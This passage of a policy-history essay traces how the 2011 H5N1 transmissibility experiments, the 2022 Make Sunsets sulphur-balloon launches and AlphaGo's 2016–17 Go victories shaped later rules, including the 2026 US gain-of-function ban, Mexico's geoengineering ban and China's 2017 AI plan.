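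### The request to withhold details

The first official reaction came from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government on dual-use research. The government had set it up after the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. In 2005 the board had unanimously supported full publication of work that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus, but on 20 December 2011 it decided that the benefits of the H5N1 studies did not outweigh the risks. It asked *Science* and *Nature*, which were considering the papers, to leave out key parts of the methods.

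The board had never before recommended withholding information from a research paper. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, later explained that the government had no system for restricting such results because it had not needed one.

The request was also hard to carry out. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government was supposed to leave basic research open or, if security required, classify it. The board wanted an arrangement between the two, in which only scientists with a legitimate need could see the details. Tu notes that hundreds of people would have qualified, and that the editors of both journals were unsure how to give them access while keeping others out.

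Tu also asks whether such a system would have stopped Bruce Ivins, the government anthrax researcher whom the FBI identified as the sender of the 2001 letters. Someone like Ivins could have made an excellent case that he had a legitimate need. Besides, many scientists outside the two laboratories already knew the methods and results. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University biologist who wanted all such research to end, called controls at the publication stage "utterly futile".

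Fouchier and Kawaoka initially accepted the board's recommendation. On 20 January 2012, they and almost forty other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might produce more transmissible forms of H5N1. No law required the pause. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which managed the board, was also the main American funder of medical research, and Tu suspects that scientists and journals had very little leverage to reject the board's advice.

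### How the first descriptions shaped the alarm

By January 2012 the press was treating the new viruses as a potential catastrophe, and much of the language came from scientists. When Fouchier first presented the Rotterdam results, at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, he said the virus spread through the air as efficiently as seasonal flu. In November he told a *Science* reporter that it was probably one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make. Paul Keim, the board's chairman, told the same reporter that anthrax was not scary at all by comparison. A *New York Times* editorial, "An Engineered Doomsday", then argued that the research should never have taken place.

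Combined with the 60 per cent death rate, these remarks suggested a virus that spread like ordinary flu and killed more than half of the people it infected, which the experiments had not shown. At a meeting in Washington on 29 February 2012, Fouchier explained that the Rotterdam virus spread less easily than seasonal or pandemic flu, and that ferrets which caught it through the air had not died. Kawaoka had already written in *Nature* that the Wisconsin virus did not kill ferrets either.

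The death rate was also a poor guide to how deadly a pandemic would be. It covered only recorded cases, and doctors are more likely to test people who are seriously ill. H5N1 reached North America in 2021, and most of the 65 or more people known to have caught it in the United States by about the end of 2024 had mild symptoms. These cases show that a death rate from one form of H5N1 can't safely be applied to another. They don't settle how deadly the earlier Asian strains were, because the virus had changed and many of the Americans were farm workers whom officials were monitoring.

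The board's request made such errors harder to correct, because journalists and most scientists could not check Fouchier's remarks against the data until the papers were published.

But careless wording explains only part of the reaction. The board's members had read the manuscripts before making their December recommendation, so they were not relying on newspapers. Many critics also objected to making any H5N1 virus that could spread between mammals, even one that left the ferrets alive, because a later experiment might produce something worse. A more careful description would probably have led to calmer press coverage, but the board might well have made the same recommendation.

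### Reversal, an export licence and publication

In February 2012 the WHO held its own meeting, where a group of prominent virologists and one bioethicist came to the opposite conclusion. They considered the research important for public health and wanted both papers published in full, once the WHO had dealt with questions of biosecurity and public communication. They also extended the pause beyond its original 60 days. The two panels may have disagreed partly because of who was on them, since virologists were likely to value this kind of research.

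At the US health department's request, the board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers and further information on risks and benefits. This time it recommended full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. One member alleged that the NIH had biased the outcome by choosing speakers and briefings that favoured publication. The government accepted the recommendation on 20 April.

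The government allowed these papers to be published but tightened its control over future work. On the first day of the board's March meeting, it issued a policy on dual-use research for every federal agency that funds biology. The policy required agencies to screen proposals involving any of fifteen dangerous pathogens and toxins. Jim Sensenbrenner, vice-chairman of the House science committee, had called the administration's handling of the affair "ad hoc, delayed, and inadequate", and the new policy did not satisfy him.

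In early April the Dutch government told Fouchier that publishing without an export licence would break the law, because Dutch export controls apply to knowledge as well as to goods. The controls normally exempt basic research, but the authorities decided not to apply the exemption here. If he published without a licence, he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. Until he had one, he could not discuss the work with foreigners. He first said he would ignore the demand, but then applied and received the licence within weeks.

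*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The attempt to keep the details out of print had failed completely after about six months. The pause in experiments lasted a year because governments needed time to write rules. Researchers ended it in January 2013, but those with American funding had to wait until the United States settled its position. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the US government released two documents on 21 February setting out new policies for work with H5N1 and other dangerous agents.

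There is good evidence that the ferret experiments caused these first American rules. The board had published a list of seven types of worrying experiment in 2007, and the H5N1 studies fell under at least two of them. The government did not turn the list into a binding policy for more than four years, then did so within about a hundred days of the board's request. The list shows that officials were already thinking about such a policy, so one might have come eventually, but the experiments are the most likely reason it came in March 2012.

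### From the 2014 funding pause to the 2026 ban

Later American policy is harder to trace to the two experiments. By 2014 people were using the term "gain-of-function research" for work that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. That year federal laboratories mishandled samples of smallpox, anthrax and H5N1. Nobody fell ill, but in October the White House stopped federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the coronaviruses SARS and MERS. The pause lasted three years.

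The accidents involved handling and storing pathogens and had little to do with making them more transmissible. The ferret studies help explain why the government still halted gain-of-function work. Critics had been campaigning against it since 2011, and the accidents strengthened their case by showing that even well-run government laboratories make mistakes.

In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a framework for deciding which of these experiments to fund. Klotz and Koblentz, who belong to a scientists' working group on arms control, said the decision ended six years of debate over the H5N1 experiments. They thought the framework's principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. By early 2019 the department had approved new projects in both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories. By then the restrictions had delayed the two groups by several years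 but had not shut them down.

The biosecurity board had begun discussing further reforms in January 2020, but set them aside so that its members could work on the Covid-19 pandemic. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the pandemic reinforced some critics' view that the government needed to oversee a broader set of viruses. Many people also suspected that Covid-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, although others think the evidence points to animals.

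Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the next policy, from May 2024, to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. The policy subjected more experiments to special review, though fewer than a proposal from the previous year would have. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and one of the best-known critics of gain-of-function research, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not give the public details of risky projects.

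In an executive order signed on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was to take effect, President Trump told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while several other experts feared that its vague wording would stop studies with high potential benefits and little risk.

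In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the July 2026 replacement policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or changing which species it infects. The list is nearly the same as the board's from 2007, so the government's idea of a worrying experiment had hardly changed in nineteen years. Earlier policies required review of such experiments, but the United States Government now refuses to fund them if they could have serious consequences for society. Its definition of those consequences explicitly includes information hazards.

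The ban covers work with any biological agent and no longer depends on a list of pathogens. Researchers whose work might produce one of the seven outcomes must submit a full assessment to an independent review body, which can recommend funding only if the project falls outside the prohibited category. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding. Experiments like those of 2011, which set out to make H5N1 spread between mammals, would almost certainly be ineligible.

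Even some supporters of tighter control doubt officials' claim that the policy replaces several subjective standards with a single clear one. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said agencies could implement it in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In 虎嗅网's Chinese account of the dispute, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease.

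According to the same account, forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain paused. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat, and some of the others are antibody studies. Both kinds of work are very different from engineering a pandemic flu virus, which supports the worry about the policy's breadth. A representative of the American Society for Microbiology, which had also objected to that breadth, told CIDRAP that the country should instead pay for safer facilities and better training.

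In late 2026 much still depended on guidance from the agencies. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, kept the flagged projects on hold until the NIH had set its own requirements and the review body existed. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage (until 17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (until mid-January 2027). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist in late November and described the NIH projects as paused.

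The two ferret experiments were therefore only partly responsible for this history. In Senate testimony, Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at the NIH, described the American system as evolving "in real-time as new threats emerge", and those threats included the anthrax letters and Covid-19. The experiments were the main cause of the 2012 pause and the rules that followed it. They contributed to the 2014 pause by making gain-of-function research a political issue. By 2025 the pandemic was a much stronger motive, and an administration that suspected a laboratory leak might have imposed a ban even if Fouchier and Kawaoka had never published.

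### Did the restrictions weaken the response to H5N1?

Several virologists believe that the restrictions left the country less prepared for the outbreak of H5N1 in American dairy cattle in 2024. Richard Webby, who directs a WHO centre on animal influenza, was emphatic that scientists would have better understood the virus and what it might do next if gain-of-function research had been more widely accepted. Felicia Goodrum of the University of Arizona said that without such research "we're just flying in the dark", and thought that it could identify worrying mutations and targets for drugs and vaccines.

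The formal restrictions are a weak explanation for any such gap. The 2012 pause lasted a year, and the funding pause ended in 2017, more than six years before the outbreak in cattle. The virologists' case therefore rests mainly on the claim that reviews delay research and deter scientists. Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher at Emory University, said that reviews could delay a project by several months or more, that it might not be approved at all, and that the uncertainty discouraged early-career scientists. This is plausible, and people who work in the field are well placed to notice such effects. But they also have an interest in lighter rules, and nobody seems to have counted the experiments that did not take place.

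Research on the virus also continued. The Los Angeles Times mentions a Scripps Research Institute finding that suggested H5N1 was closer to threatening people than scientists had thought.

Lipsitch replied that gain-of-function studies could not have answered the most urgent questions in 2024. Officials needed to know which animals had the virus, which people had been near them, how many of those people had caught it and how ill they became. Nicholas Evans, a bioethicist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, said agricultural and health regulators had shown so little interest in the outbreak that it seemed absurd to think more of this very specialised research would have made a material difference.

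Critics also doubt that the results of such experiments apply outside the laboratory. Evolution is partly random, so a natural virus may take a different route from the one researchers observe. Lipsitch cited a study in which changes from the 2011 experiments had a completely different effect in a slightly different strain. If this is typical, it reduces the benefits of the research more than the risks, because the benefits depend on natural viruses behaving like the laboratory strain. The main risks are that the laboratory strain itself could escape or that someone could copy it from a published paper.

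Webby and Casadevall argued that the same experiments already happen naturally on farms, with far fewer precautions than in a secure laboratory. This is a good reason to want to know what the virus might do next, but a weaker reason to run any particular experiment, because laboratory work adds to the natural risk. The added risk is worth taking only if the results lead to useful action.

In *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research*, the British virologist Barclay argues that tracing the steps by which an animal virus could adapt to people can help authorities and health systems prepare. She favours the United Kingdom's approach, which she calls cautious yet open, along with safety rules that funders and regulators agree on internationally.

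The evidence from 2024 favors the critics' argument about the response to the outbreak. None of the virologists identified a decision that officials would have made differently with more gain-of-function results. The 2012 pause seems to have done little harm, and it gave governments time to write rules that they should have had already. The evidence on the longer restrictions is more mixed, since the benefits of basic research often come slowly and in ways that one outbreak would not reveal. The judgment on the 2012 pause should not extend to the 2026 ban, which covers many more pathogens and has no end date.

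### Surveillance and vaccines

Fouchier and Kawaoka had hoped that their results would improve surveillance and speed up work on vaccines. The United States was already funding both through a $7.1 billion plan that President George W. Bush had set up to prepare for a flu pandemic. The plan helped create national and global surveillance networks and paid for stockpiles of vaccines and antiviral drugs. It also put millions of dollars into laboratory research. The ferret experiments took place during this boom in funding and were partly a result of it.

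It is difficult to find a government vaccine purchase or new surveillance network that resulted from the experiments. The clearest benefit was a more modest one, an inventory of genetic changes in H5N1 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compiled in 2012 for surveillance laboratories to look out for. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, considers the two studies extremely useful as a guide to what to watch for, and Lakdawala says that experiments from that period left scientists better prepared.

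Such a list is useful only if someone is collecting samples and has the authority to act on them. According to Evans and Lipsitch, the American response lacked this in 2024. Farmers were still moving cattle around the country with little regulation, and the experiments could not change that. The researchers had given health authorities better information about a threat they already took seriously on paper, but had much less influence over farming, where many of the important decisions were made.

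Farming remains a weak point in biosecurity. Think Global Health's *Bird Flu on Utah Mink Farm Raises Biosecurity Questions* describes an H5N1 outbreak among farmed mink, close relatives of the ferrets used in the 2011 experiments. It warns that the outbreak puts the public at risk and that a bill in Congress could expand fur farming.

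## The 2022 sulphur balloon launches and Mexico's geoengineering ban

Flu researchers agreed to their own pause in 2012, but outsiders have imposed the halts in solar geoengineering. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most often by putting fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. It looks cheap and technically simple, but nobody knows well how large-scale use would affect rainfall, the ozone layer or relations between countries.

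### Two balloons in Baja California

In April 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released two weather balloons containing a few grams of sulphur dioxide from Mexico's Baja California peninsula without asking anyone's permission. He had made the gas by burning a sulphur-based fungicide on a grill, and he added what he guessed was the right amount of helium. He expected the balloons to burst in the stratosphere, but they carried no instruments, so he does not know whether they did.

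Temple (2022) broke the story in *MIT Technology Review* on 24 December. By then Iseman and Andrew Song had founded a company, Make Sunsets, which had raised $750,000 and was selling "cooling credits" at $10 each. For each credit, the company promised to put one gram of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, which it said would offset the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide for a year. *No Governance Is Governance* (Carabajal, Santi and colleagues, 2025) calls this formula misleading because the sulphur is gone after about a year, while the carbon dioxide stays for centuries.

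David Keith, a Harvard physicist who has studied solar geoengineering for many years, told Temple that each balloon carried less than 10 grams of sulphur, whereas a commercial flight can emit about 100 grams a minute.

The launches were also a weak existence proof, because people already knew that a balloon could carry gas, and a 2018 white paper had described this kind of do-it-yourself scheme. Iseman did show that one person could start without any government noticing for eight months.

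### What the founders wanted

Iseman explained his aims to Temple before Mexico had reacted, so the interview is better evidence of them than anything he said later. He described the company as part business and part provocation. He hoped to drive public debate and help a field that had struggled to start even small outdoor experiments. He also wanted to create as much cooling as he responsibly could, as quickly as possible. He gave a more modest reason for the April launches: "Basically, it was to confirm that I could do it."

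In February 2023 he went further in TIME's *Inside a Controversial Startup's Risky Attempt to Control Our Climate*, saying he would gladly go bankrupt and spend a week in jail if the result was an international consensus to geoengineer the world properly.

Iseman expected critics and researchers to pillory him, but he did not expect a ban. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Gizmodo, that he had "expected and hoped for dialogue" and that the speed and scope of Mexico's response surprised him. Shuchi Talati, who was setting up a nonprofit on the governance of solar geoengineering, warned in Temple's article that the launches could reduce research funding, weaken government support for trusted studies and accelerate calls for restrictions. About ten years earlier, an American businessman had reportedly dumped a large quantity of iron sulphate in the ocean to feed plankton, and critics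 said that this had stunted research in that field.

### The announcement of January 2023

Mexico responded on 13 January 2023, twenty days after Temple's article. The environment ministry, Semarnat, and the national science council, Conacyt, announced that they would act to prohibit solar geoengineering experiments and, where necessary, stop them. Conacyt's *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023) promised a "strategy" for doing so and gave three main reasons:

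- Make Sunsets had launched its balloons without notice, and without the consent of the government or the surrounding communities.
- The precautionary principle allows a government to act against a serious risk before the science is certain. The announcement cited studies that predicted droughts, torrential rain and damage to the ozone layer.
- A 2010 decision under the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity had, in the government's words, established a moratorium on deploying geoengineering that was still in force.

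The third reason was weaker than it sounded. As Carabajal and colleagues explain, the 2010 decision encourages governments to refrain from geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, but exempts small-scale scientific research. Agustín Ávila, a senior climate official at the environment ministry, conceded in his talk slides, *Geoingenieria Climatica*, that the convention had no direct link to geoengineering, though he thought it could still apply. Iseman's launches also fit the decision poorly, since they were far too small to count as deployment and, without instruments, were hardly research.

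The launches almost certainly caused the announcement, which names the company and describes what it did. Mexico had co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on governing geoengineering in 2019, which its backers withdrew for lack of consensus, but nothing suggests that the country was preparing a ban before the launches.

### Did a binding rule follow?

Mexico had apparently not yet put its ban into law by May 2023. In April, a second government statement, Conacyt's *México antepone el principio precautorio y la justicia climática* (2023), repeated that Mexico would not allow geoengineering experiments but said that officials were still studying the legal measures. Climate Home News' *Mexico launches global push for geoengineering restrictions* reported that the environment ministry was then drafting an official standard and had set no date for it. In C2G's *An interview with Agustín Ávila*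 (2023), recorded in May, Ávila promised a decree "in the near future".

Mexico's so-called ban is a statement of policy. In July 2025 Carabajal and colleagues still wrote of Mexico's "intention to ban" experiments. Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated in April 2025 that Mexico had banned Make Sunsets, and then withdrew the claim. Rules for the wider region are also at an early stage. Legal Planet's *Legislating Sunlight Reflection in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026) reports that the region's interparliamentary body has asked one of its commissions to develop a model law with provisions on geoengineering.

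It still had an effect within days. *Mexico cracks down on solar geoengineering, forcing startup to pause operations* (Clifford, 2023) reported on 18 January that Make Sunsets would stop until the rules were clearer. The company had planned three more launches that month, with between 10 and 500 grams of sulphur dioxide. On 12 February, Iseman and Song released three balloons from a park in Reno, Nevada. Mexico had got the launches out of its territory, but Janos Pasztor, who ran an organisation advising on the governance of such technologies, pointed out that an experiment in a neighbouring country has the same effect on the world.

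### Inquiries and bans in the United States

After Make Sunsets' Nevada launches, SilverLining, an environmental group that supports geoengineering research, called the company's cooling credits a "snake oil sales pitch" and asked the authorities to intervene. State officials then received a flood of calls, some repeating a rumour that hundreds of balloons were going up. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration said Make Sunsets had not reported its launches in advance, as the law required.

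On 15 April 2025 the EPA (2025) sent the company a formal demand for information, about an issue that it said officials had first identified in 2023. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the business showed how "climate extremism has overtaken common sense". The company's launches were the subject of this inquiry and so clearly helped to cause it, but politics may explain the timing. Iseman, in a reply that SRM360, a website about solar geoengineering, published, called it "obvious political theater" and noted that the agency had relaxed emission rules for coal plants the same week. Make Sunsets was still in business in December 2026, with 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

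SRM360 traces US state bills against outdoor geoengineering back to about 2014, eight years before Iseman's first balloon. Many more followed between 2024 and 2026, and Tennessee and Florida enacted bans on deployment. In a primer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) finds that some of this legislation confuses solar geoengineering with weather modification and with "chemtrails". The chemtrails theory falsely holds that the trails behind aircraft are chemicals that someone is secretly spraying. People who believe this think the spraying began long ago, so their alarm did not depend on the start-up's launches.

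Make Sunsets may have helped the sponsors of these bills by giving them a real company to point to, and the rumours in Nevada show how easily a few balloons could be exaggerated into hundreds. But it is hard to find evidence that either state would have voted differently without the company. The campaign has since gained its own organisations. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) describes one called The GeoFight, which is using lawsuits, donations and social media to influence the debate.

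### Experiments that asked first

Iseman's failure to ask permission seems not to have been the whole problem, since researchers who did ask were also stopped. The best-known example is SCoPEx, a Harvard project on which Keith and colleagues worked for years. They planned to release a small amount of calcium carbonate dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. They chose Sweden for a first flight in 2021, which would only have tested equipment, without releasing any dust. Environmentalists and Saami groups objected, and the Saami accused the researchers of lacking respect for "Mother Earth". According to Climate Home News, the Swedish government then grounded the study. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

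Opposition to geoengineering as a whole was therefore strong before Make Sunsets became known. In 2022 a group of academics and campaigners had also proposed an international agreement to prohibit outdoor experiments and public research funding. *Why new proposals to restrict geoengineering are misguided* (2024), an opinion piece in MIT Technology Review, argues that the growing interest in small outdoor experiments itself triggered calls to restrict the field.

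Press coverage of Make Sunsets suggests the same. Carabajal and colleagues classified the risks mentioned in 89 newspaper articles about the company. Unintended effects on the planet made up 28.9 per cent of the mentions, and the company's failure to involve local communities only 6.9 per cent. Journalists wrote mostly about the dangers of the technology, even though the two men behind the launches had not asked anyone. Governments may have had different priorities from the newspapers, though.

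The lack of consent clearly mattered in Mexico. Ávila called the launches a violation of national sovereignty and asked why an American company had not done its experiments at home. A permit system would have dealt with unauthorised launches, but Ávila said that Mexico would allow no solar geoengineering research or experimentation at all. He regarded the technology as a speculative business that diverted money from cutting emissions, an objection that would apply equally to a university with the required permits.

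The most plausible explanation is that geoengineering was likely to face restrictions somewhere, and that the unilateral launches are why they came in Mexico and in January 2023. The launches also help explain why Mexico's response was broader than Sweden's. Sweden stopped a single project, while Mexico announced a nationwide policy and planned to persuade other countries to follow.

### The founders' reply and the cost to research

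Iseman's best argument for launching without consulting anyone is that Harvard's SCoPEx team spent years on consultation and never flew. He told Reuters that his company would have no need to act if the "responsible experts" were solving the problem. One critic objected that a for-profit company has a financial reason to keep releasing balloons even if the effects could be harmful. Iseman replied, in CICOES's *Startups Want To Cool Earth By Reflecting Sunlight*, that all change is scary and that "someday maybe" was no excuse for avoiding bold action. His case would be stronger if his flights had produced useful data. He took no measurements on the first two, and he and Song did not count the three in Reno towards the credits they had sold because they could not confirm the altitude or the amount of gas.

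The founders partly gave way on consent, writing on their blog that they regretted not having considered local engagement sooner. But TIME found no sign that they had consulted anyone in Nevada a few weeks later. Iseman said consultation was unnecessary because the area was thinly populated and, this time, he was not in a foreign country.

Many researchers thought the launches had harmed their field. Carabajal's team found that most coverage did not distinguish experiments meant to produce knowledge from those that were not, which made the word "experiment" itself sound irresponsible. Ignacio Mastroleo, a member of the team, says in the Degrees Initiative's *Solar geoengineering stunt in Mexico prompts calls for governance discussions* that a case like this can threaten all responsible research, and that Mexico's announcement also failed to make this distinction. The Degrees Initiative funds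 research on solar geoengineering in developing countries, including the team's study, so it has a stake in the question. The complaint about Mexico is fair, since Ávila explicitly ruled out research, but it is harder to name a Mexican study that the announcement stopped.

Temple reported in *What Mexico's planned geoengineering restrictions mean for the future of the field* that some people in the field hoped the affair would lead more countries to write clear rules for research. Keith called the launch a "stunt" and said that running such work as a start-up was "a terrible idea", but he later conceded that stunts can change minds.

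Talati's forecast has proved about half right. Calls for restrictions did accelerate, at least in Mexico, but funding does not seem to have suffered overall. By the spring of 2023, sixty scientists had signed a letter supporting more research, the United Nations Environment Programme had recommended further study, and the Degrees Initiative had awarded $900,000 to scientists in Chile, India, Nigeria and other countries. In 2026 Legal Planet listed increased public research funding and a well-funded private venture among the developments drawing attention to the field. Iseman got the public debate he wanted, but he had also wanted to make outdoor experiments easier, and Mexico, where he started, now says it will not allow them.

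## AlphaGo and China's 2017 national AI plan

Make Sunsets' balloons carried far too little sulphur to affect the climate, yet Mexico responded with a national policy. Another demonstration that was harmless in itself took place in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Sixteen months later China announced a plan to lead the world in artificial intelligence by 2030. Many writers call the match China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States into a space race.

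### The matches and their purpose

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. The board allows about 10^170 positions, so a computer can't win by checking every line of play. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo to narrow the search. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) explains how it worked. The program first learned which moves were plausible from human experts' games. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reinforced the strategies that won. During a match, it examined only the most promising continuations and chose the move most likely to lead to a win.

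DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in a January 2016 paper in *Nature*. In March the program won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 world titles. Many experts had expected such a win to take another decade. In May 2017, at Wuzhen in eastern China, AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player then ranked first in the world.

DeepMind had wanted to show more than skill at Go. In January 2016, Google's *AlphaGo* stressed that the program used general learning techniques instead of hand-written rules, and expressed the hope that these could one day help with important real-world problems. After the Seoul match, Google gave climate change and disease diagnosis as examples. *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players* (Hassabis and Fan, 2017) presented the Wuzhen event as a festival that DeepMind would hold with the China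 Go Association and the Chinese government.

These are public statements by a company promoting its work, and they leave out a commercial motive. Google had withdrawn its search engine from China seven years before the Wuzhen match, and Fortune (2017) reported that the company was trying to win Beijing's favor in the hope of returning.

DeepMind was also willing to share its methods. In *AlphaGo's next move*, Hassabis and Silver (2017) promised another paper and hoped that other developers would use it to build strong Go programs, so rivals who copied AlphaGo were doing what DeepMind wanted. In January 2018, a program from the Chinese company Tencent beat Ke Jie despite giving him a two-stone head start, according to Axios' *Chinese AI isn't beating the U.S. yet* (2018).

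### Go in China and the ban on live coverage

Go probably began in China more than 2,500 years ago. It was one of the four arts a Chinese scholar had to master, along with calligraphy, painting and the guqin, a stringed instrument.

The Seoul match drew a huge Chinese audience, though estimates of its size differ widely. Google counted 60 million online viewers in China, according to the Macau Daily Times. Lee, a Beijing investor whose book *AI Superpowers* did much to popularise the Sputnik comparison, gives more than 280 million. Lee's figure is probably too high, since Hassabis puts the worldwide audience at only "over 200 million", though television might explain some of the gap between Lee's figure and Google's. Lee also says most Americans barely noticed the match.

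Shortly before the first game at Wuzhen, the Chinese authorities banned live coverage. The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark* quotes a notice barring all websites, "without exception", from streaming the match. The ban also covered text commentary and social media. One streaming site in Shanghai had to withdraw staff it had already sent to the venue, while others got round the ban by replaying the moves on their own boards. DeepMind showed the games on YouTube, which China blocks.

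The Irish Times suggests that the government feared a humiliating defeat for a country that cares deeply about Go. AFP's *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) reported online speculation that the real problem was Google, whose logos were clearly visible in the broadcasts. Censorship orders are officially secret, so nobody outside the government can confirm either explanation.

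Whatever its motive, the ban weakens the comparison with Sputnik. Americans could see the satellite in the night sky, and their anxiety put pressure on the government. In 2017 Chinese officials helped host a match and then stopped the public from watching it live, which was unlikely to rouse the country over a defeat.

### What the plan contains

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and published it on 20 July. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives three deadlines, each with targets for the size of the AI industry in yuan.

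| Deadline | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

One trillion yuan was then about $150 billion. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) cites an estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the first target required tenfold growth in three years. The plan acknowledges that China had produced few major original results in basic theory and algorithms, lagged in high-end chips and had far too few leading researchers.

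Military provisions appear throughout the plan. Its goals for both 2025 and 2030 include wide use of AI in national defence. Military and civilian researchers are to share resources and adapt each other's results, and new computing and data platforms are to serve both. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) adds that the State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. Two departments of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, were involved when the government formally launched the plan in November 2017.

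Defence was only one of the plan's many aims. Creemers, who helped to translate the plan, warns against reading it as a bid for world domination, because it was written mostly to address problems at home, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population. He also says it is "not a moonshot", because it lists many wishes with little explanation of how to fulfil them.

### Evidence that the match triggered the plan

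The claim that AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment rests largely on two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI and spoke anonymously to the New York Times in July 2017. According to Quartz, they said the Go defeats had played a role in the State Council's ambitions. The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI* (2017) adds that the two had helped shape the plan. Ding and Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* repeat the claim. The repetition makes it look better supported than it is, because all four accounts rely on the same Times interview.

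The professors were well placed to know, and they spoke within days of the plan's publication. But they were describing other people's motives, and nobody can check who the professors were. Academics who work on AI policy might also be inclined to remember a dramatic turning point for their subject.

Lee's account is mostly about business. He says China "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" after the Seoul match, and that in 2017 Chinese investors supplied 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI, overtaking the United States for the first time. Lee runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, so he has an interest in describing a boom. Figures in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019) suggest the boom was rather narrow. Chinese start-ups raised nearly $5 billion in 2017 in only 19 deals, while American ones raised $4.4 billion in 155.

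Lee also notes that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. The timing was a coincidence, or nearly so. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese defence technology, writes in The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* that the central authorities had approved the drafting of an AI plan by July 2016, ten months before the Wuzhen match. Only the Seoul match was early enough to have prompted that decision, and Kania thinks it did so "in part". An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, goes further, saying that China learned from the Seoul match that AI would decide future economic and military superiority and that the West was ahead.

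Records from 2016 support the more cautious version. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, had their biggest spike of the year right after AlphaGo's victory. In April 2016, Chinese military thinkers, including some from the Academy of Military Science, attended a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making. The workshop is the best evidence because it took place within weeks of the match and mentioned it in its title. It shows that part of the armed forces took AlphaGo seriously, but holding a workshop did not commit them to any spending.

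South Korea's government pledged 1 trillion won for AI after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean, in Seoul. If a Go match prompted that pledge, it is more plausible that one also influenced China's government.

### Earlier plans and the American reports

Ding treats the belief that Chinese AI planning began in July 2017 as a myth. The State Council's plan, he finds, formalised a good deal of existing work and signalled that the national leadership now stood behind it. Much of that work was older than AlphaGo:

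- New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* traces some of the underlying technology to the 863 and 973 programmes, which paid for applied and basic research respectively. The first of these dates from the 1980s.
- In 2006 a long-term science plan set up 16 national "megaprojects" and told Chinese researchers to rely less on foreign technology.
- Baidu founded an institute for deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, in 2013. Two years later its chief executive, Robin Li, proposed a state-funded "China Brain" project and said that military money would be welcome. Kania notes that the 2017 plan resembles this proposal.
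- The armed forces had begun to invest more in AI after 2014, when the Pentagon announced a strategy of using new technology to stay ahead of its rivals.

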